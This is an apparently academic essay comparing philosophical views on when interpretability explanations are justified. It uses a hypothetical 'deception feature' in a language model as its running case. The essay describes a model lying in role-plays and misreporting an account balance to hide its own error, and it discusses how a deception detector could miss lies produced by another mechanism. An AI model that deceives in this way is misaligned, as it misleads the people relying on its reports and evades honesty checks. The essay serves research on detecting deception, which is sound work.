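This argument requires that false explanations rarely succeed. But Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible explanations that all scored perfectly on one small network, so some false explanations succeed without any miracle. The argument therefore can't show that a successful explanation is the only one, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that ur-explanations are unique.

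They address competing explanations in a companion paper. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two teams that studied the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that cannot both be right. They suggest choosing between such explanations by their "explanatory virtues", which are properties that they take to indicate truth. Examples are success on data that nobody had when the explanation was made, and the ability to account for many observations together. Another virtue, borrowed from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary. An explanation *E* is hard to vary if no small edit to it raises

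log P(data | *E*) − *k*(*E*),

where *k* measures complexity. Suppose the deception feature is inactive on some lies about money, and the researcher changes its label to "deception, except about money". If the exception takes 10 bits to state and raises the log-probability of her data by 3 bits, the new label scores 7 bits lower. The result depends on how she measures complexity, and different measures can rank explanations differently.

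### The sceptical view

The realist programme also assumes that people can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call "weak explanatory optimism". They use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that a network relies on but people could never grasp. They offer no argument for weak explanatory optimism, and say that a convincing case against it should lead researchers to reconsider the whole field.

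*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, makes such a case. It compares language models to the weather, which meteorologists study without tracing single molecules. It argues that a paragraph is unlikely to capture what terabytes of weights do, and that if one could, a far smaller model should be able to do the same work. Short explanations also leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

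The author adds that the field's record is poor. In 2021, researchers found a clear theme in the sentences that most activated one neuron in BERT, but the theme disappeared when they used another dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months tracing one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. The parts they identified performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

The argument about terabytes counts against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but not against explaining one behaviour. Wang and colleagues' circuit, for example, covers one kind of sentence and leaves out most of what GPT-2 does. The point about rare cases is a more serious objection when the behaviour is deception, because the lies that matter most may look nothing like the role-plays a researcher used to find a deception feature.

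The essay calls the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". It doesn't discuss attribution graphs, and it predates the experiments in which Gurnee and colleagues changed a model's answers by swapping one concept for another. Those results are evidence against such a broad claim, although the swaps often failed.

The author prefers representation engineering, which involves finding patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty and using them to control a model. This may well be a better way to control models. But someone who claims that such a pattern represents honesty still has to rule out that it instead represents whether a text is fictional, false or about lying.

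### The pragmatist view

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the position that a network has no single correct explanation, because different purposes call for different descriptions. Once a researcher has fixed her purpose, though, how well an explanation serves it is an objective matter. The paper treats an explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model that answers questions about the network, and asks researchers to specify three things:

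- μ, a distribution of causal queries. Each query is a question with a definite answer, such as what the network would output if someone set an activation to zero.
- ℰ, the class of admissible explanations, such as linear probes or circuits.
- *D*, a measure of the error in an answer.

The quality of an explanation *e* is then its expected error:

*L*(*e*) = average, over queries *q* drawn from μ, of *D*(the network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)

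Several familiar scores fit this formula. For interchange-intervention accuracy, the queries are swaps between pairs of inputs, the explanations are alignments between an algorithm and the network, and each error is 0 or 1, so the accuracy is 1 − *L*.

The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- Estimation error: the result would change with another sample or random start, or the researcher ran many tests without correcting for their number.
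- Misspecification: even the best explanation in the class fits badly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch: the researcher measured one quantity and made a claim about another, as with the sentiment probe on BERT.

Non-identifiability has two sources. In underspecification, the data are too weak to distinguish between candidate explanations, as when many probes fit the same recordings. Researchers can reduce it by narrowing the class of explanations, for example by allowing only simple probes. In overdetermination, the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. Narrowing the class doesn't solve this, because the excluded explanations may describe mechanisms that exist. Researchers need to query the network further, usually through more targeted interventions.

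A small network from the paper shows the difference. It copies its input, 0 or 1, into two parts, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either part holds 1. A circuit in this example keeps some parts and fixes the others at zero.

| | Output without intervention | Output for input 0 with *A* set to 1 | Output for input 0 with *B* set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | Same as the input | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with *A* only | Same as the input | 1 | 0 |
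| Circuit with *B* only | Same as the input | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | Same as the input | 1 | 1 |

Without interventions, all three circuits fit the network perfectly. A preference for small circuits would reject the only one that describes the whole network and leave a tie between the other two. Because *A* and *B* play identical roles, no measure of simplicity that treats them alike can break the tie. The two interventions rule out both smaller circuits and leave the one with both parts. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. If they can't find any that do, the paper recommends reporting all the surviving explanations.

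The main difficulty with this view is that a researcher can pick queries on which her favourite explanation does well. The paper concedes this and requires only that she report which ones she chose. Readers can then see how narrow the claim is, but a safety team still has to decide which queries matter. For deception, these include queries about situations nobody has thought to test.

### Whether a good surrogate represents the network

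On a deflationary account, a surrogate with a low error represents the network, since people can use it to draw justified conclusions about the chosen queries. In DEKI's terms, the key translates each of the surrogate's answers into a claim about what the network would do. But the surrogate may represent only those answers. A table listing the network's answer to every query would have no error, and its entries would not need to correspond to parts of the network. On the accounts Kieval calls substantive, the table would not represent a mechanism.

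A pragmatist could reply that if a surrogate answers every query anyone cares about, whether it also represents the network makes no difference to any prediction. That is true for those queries, but someone who relies on the surrogate for a new query needs a reason to expect a correct answer. A match between the surrogate's parts and the network's would be one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* allows for realism but points out that realists, too, need evidence that singles out one algorithm.

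### The causal ladder

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, take their standard from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorted causal questions onto three rungs of a ladder. Evidence from one rung doesn't by itself support claims on a higher one. They illustrate this with a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
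|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations differ between requests the model refuses and requests it answers? | Refusal is readable from this layer | Whether this layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change has this effect under the tested conditions | Whether this is the refusal mechanism, and whether the effect holds for new attacks |
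| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model gave a harmful answer, would a certain change have made it refuse? | The change would have caused a refusal in that run | Whether it would do so on other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers to see how closely researchers keep to their evidence. About half could be read as stronger than the method supported. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than its findings. The figure also depends on their decisions about which level of claim a verb such as "encodes" expresses.

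Evidence from the right rung may still fit several explanations, as when two concepts always occur together in the data. Joshi and colleagues call a vector that reliably steers a model a "control handle". Claiming that the model represents the concept being steered means claiming that the vector corresponds to a variable the model itself uses. That claim is supported if the vector works in new settings, affects little else and combines predictably with other interventions.

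They use the same reasoning against a purely pragmatic approach, in which researchers judge methods by their success at proxy tasks. Success at a proxy task supports a conclusion about the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations under which the method would succeed at the proxy task but fail at the real goal. For example, a feature that tracks fiction could pass as a lie detector in role-plays but miss a lie in a financial report.

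One objection is that the third rung is easier to reach in a network than in most sciences. A doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, but a researcher can rerun a prompt with the same random seed and one activation changed, so a counterfactual about an activation in a single run is just another intervention. Joshi and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that the researcher must still specify what stays fixed, such as whether other attention heads can compensate for one she removes.

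Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to test than counterfactuals about activations. Suppose a researcher asks whether the model would have told the truth if it had not intended to deceive. To test this, she has to know which activations make up the intention, which is what she was trying to find out.

### Principles from neuroscience

Hu and colleagues draw on the history of neuroscience, where researchers once hoped to explain perception by finding single cells that respond to faces. They set out principles that separate the questions this hope ran together:

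- Measurement: how much does the result depend on the way researchers obtained it?
- Object: is the feature, neuron or circuit the right unit for explaining this behaviour?
- Use: does the network use the information?
- Role: what operation does the component perform?
- Organization: how do the components depend on one another?
- Invariance: what stays the same across conditions, training runs or models?

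A single study need not answer all of these questions, and researchers may need to revisit earlier ones after answering later ones. For example, the answer to the last question can change which object is the right one to explain. In some circuits, the algorithm stays fairly consistent across training and model size while the components that carry it out change, so the algorithm is the better object of explanation.

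Their example of organization comes from mice that had to hold a planned movement in mind during a delay. Activity in a motor area in each half of the brain predicts the movement. Nuo Li and colleagues briefly silenced this area on one side, and its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Either side can therefore maintain the plan and restore the other. An experimenter who silenced only one side might have concluded that it didn't matter, as someone who deleted only *A* from the two-part network would.

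A researcher can use these principles to decide what to ask next, but not to judge when an answer is good enough. Searching for invariance also risks favoring vague descriptions, because they are the most stable. For example, "the network solves the task" is true of every network that solves it, whatever its mechanism. A stable description is informative only if it also rules out some of the ways the network might have worked, which is close to what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call precision.

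### Four verdicts on the deception feature

Under all four proposals, the evidence from the role-plays does not support the plain claim "this feature represents deception", but for different reasons.

| Proposal | What the present evidence supports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Realist | A candidate for one part of a mechanism | The steps from the prompt to the lie, and evidence that the network, and not only the autoencoder, has this variable |
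| Pragmatist | The feature predicts and changes false statements on prompts like those tested | A stated set of queries, a comparison with randomized networks, and a search for rival features |
| Causal ladder | False statements are readable from the feature, and changing it changes how often they occur | Evidence that the model's own computation uses a variable for deception |
| Hu and colleagues | The feature has some causal influence | Its role, its relation to other components, and a reason to think that a single feature is the right object |

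Suppose the researcher retrains the autoencoder and finds a second feature that predicts and steers lies equally well but points in a different direction. A pragmatist would report both features, while a realist would keep looking, since the network's own variable might be either one, a combination of them or something else. Joshi and colleagues would claim only the structure that both solutions share, because they think identifiability is about what structure can be recovered, not which entities exist. Hu and colleagues would suspect that a single direction was the wrong object to study and would look at the subspace that contains both directions.

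Now suppose she stays with the first feature and tests it outside role-plays. It is active when the model misreports an account balance to hide an error, and deleting it makes the report truthful. It stays inactive in fiction and when the model makes an honest mistake. These results count against the rival readings, and all four proposals would allow a stronger claim. The pragmatist could say that the feature tracks deliberate falsehood across the situations tested, and might see no further question about representation. The realist would still want to know how the model decides to mislead and how the feature contributes.

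The difference affects how people can use the feature. A developer who wants an alarm needs the feature to be active during most lies of the kinds she expects, and the pragmatist's evidence could be enough to show that. An auditor who wants to conclude that a model is honest because the feature is inactive needs to know that the model can't deceive without activating it. Overdetermination makes this hard to establish, because a second mechanism could produce lies while the feature is inactive.
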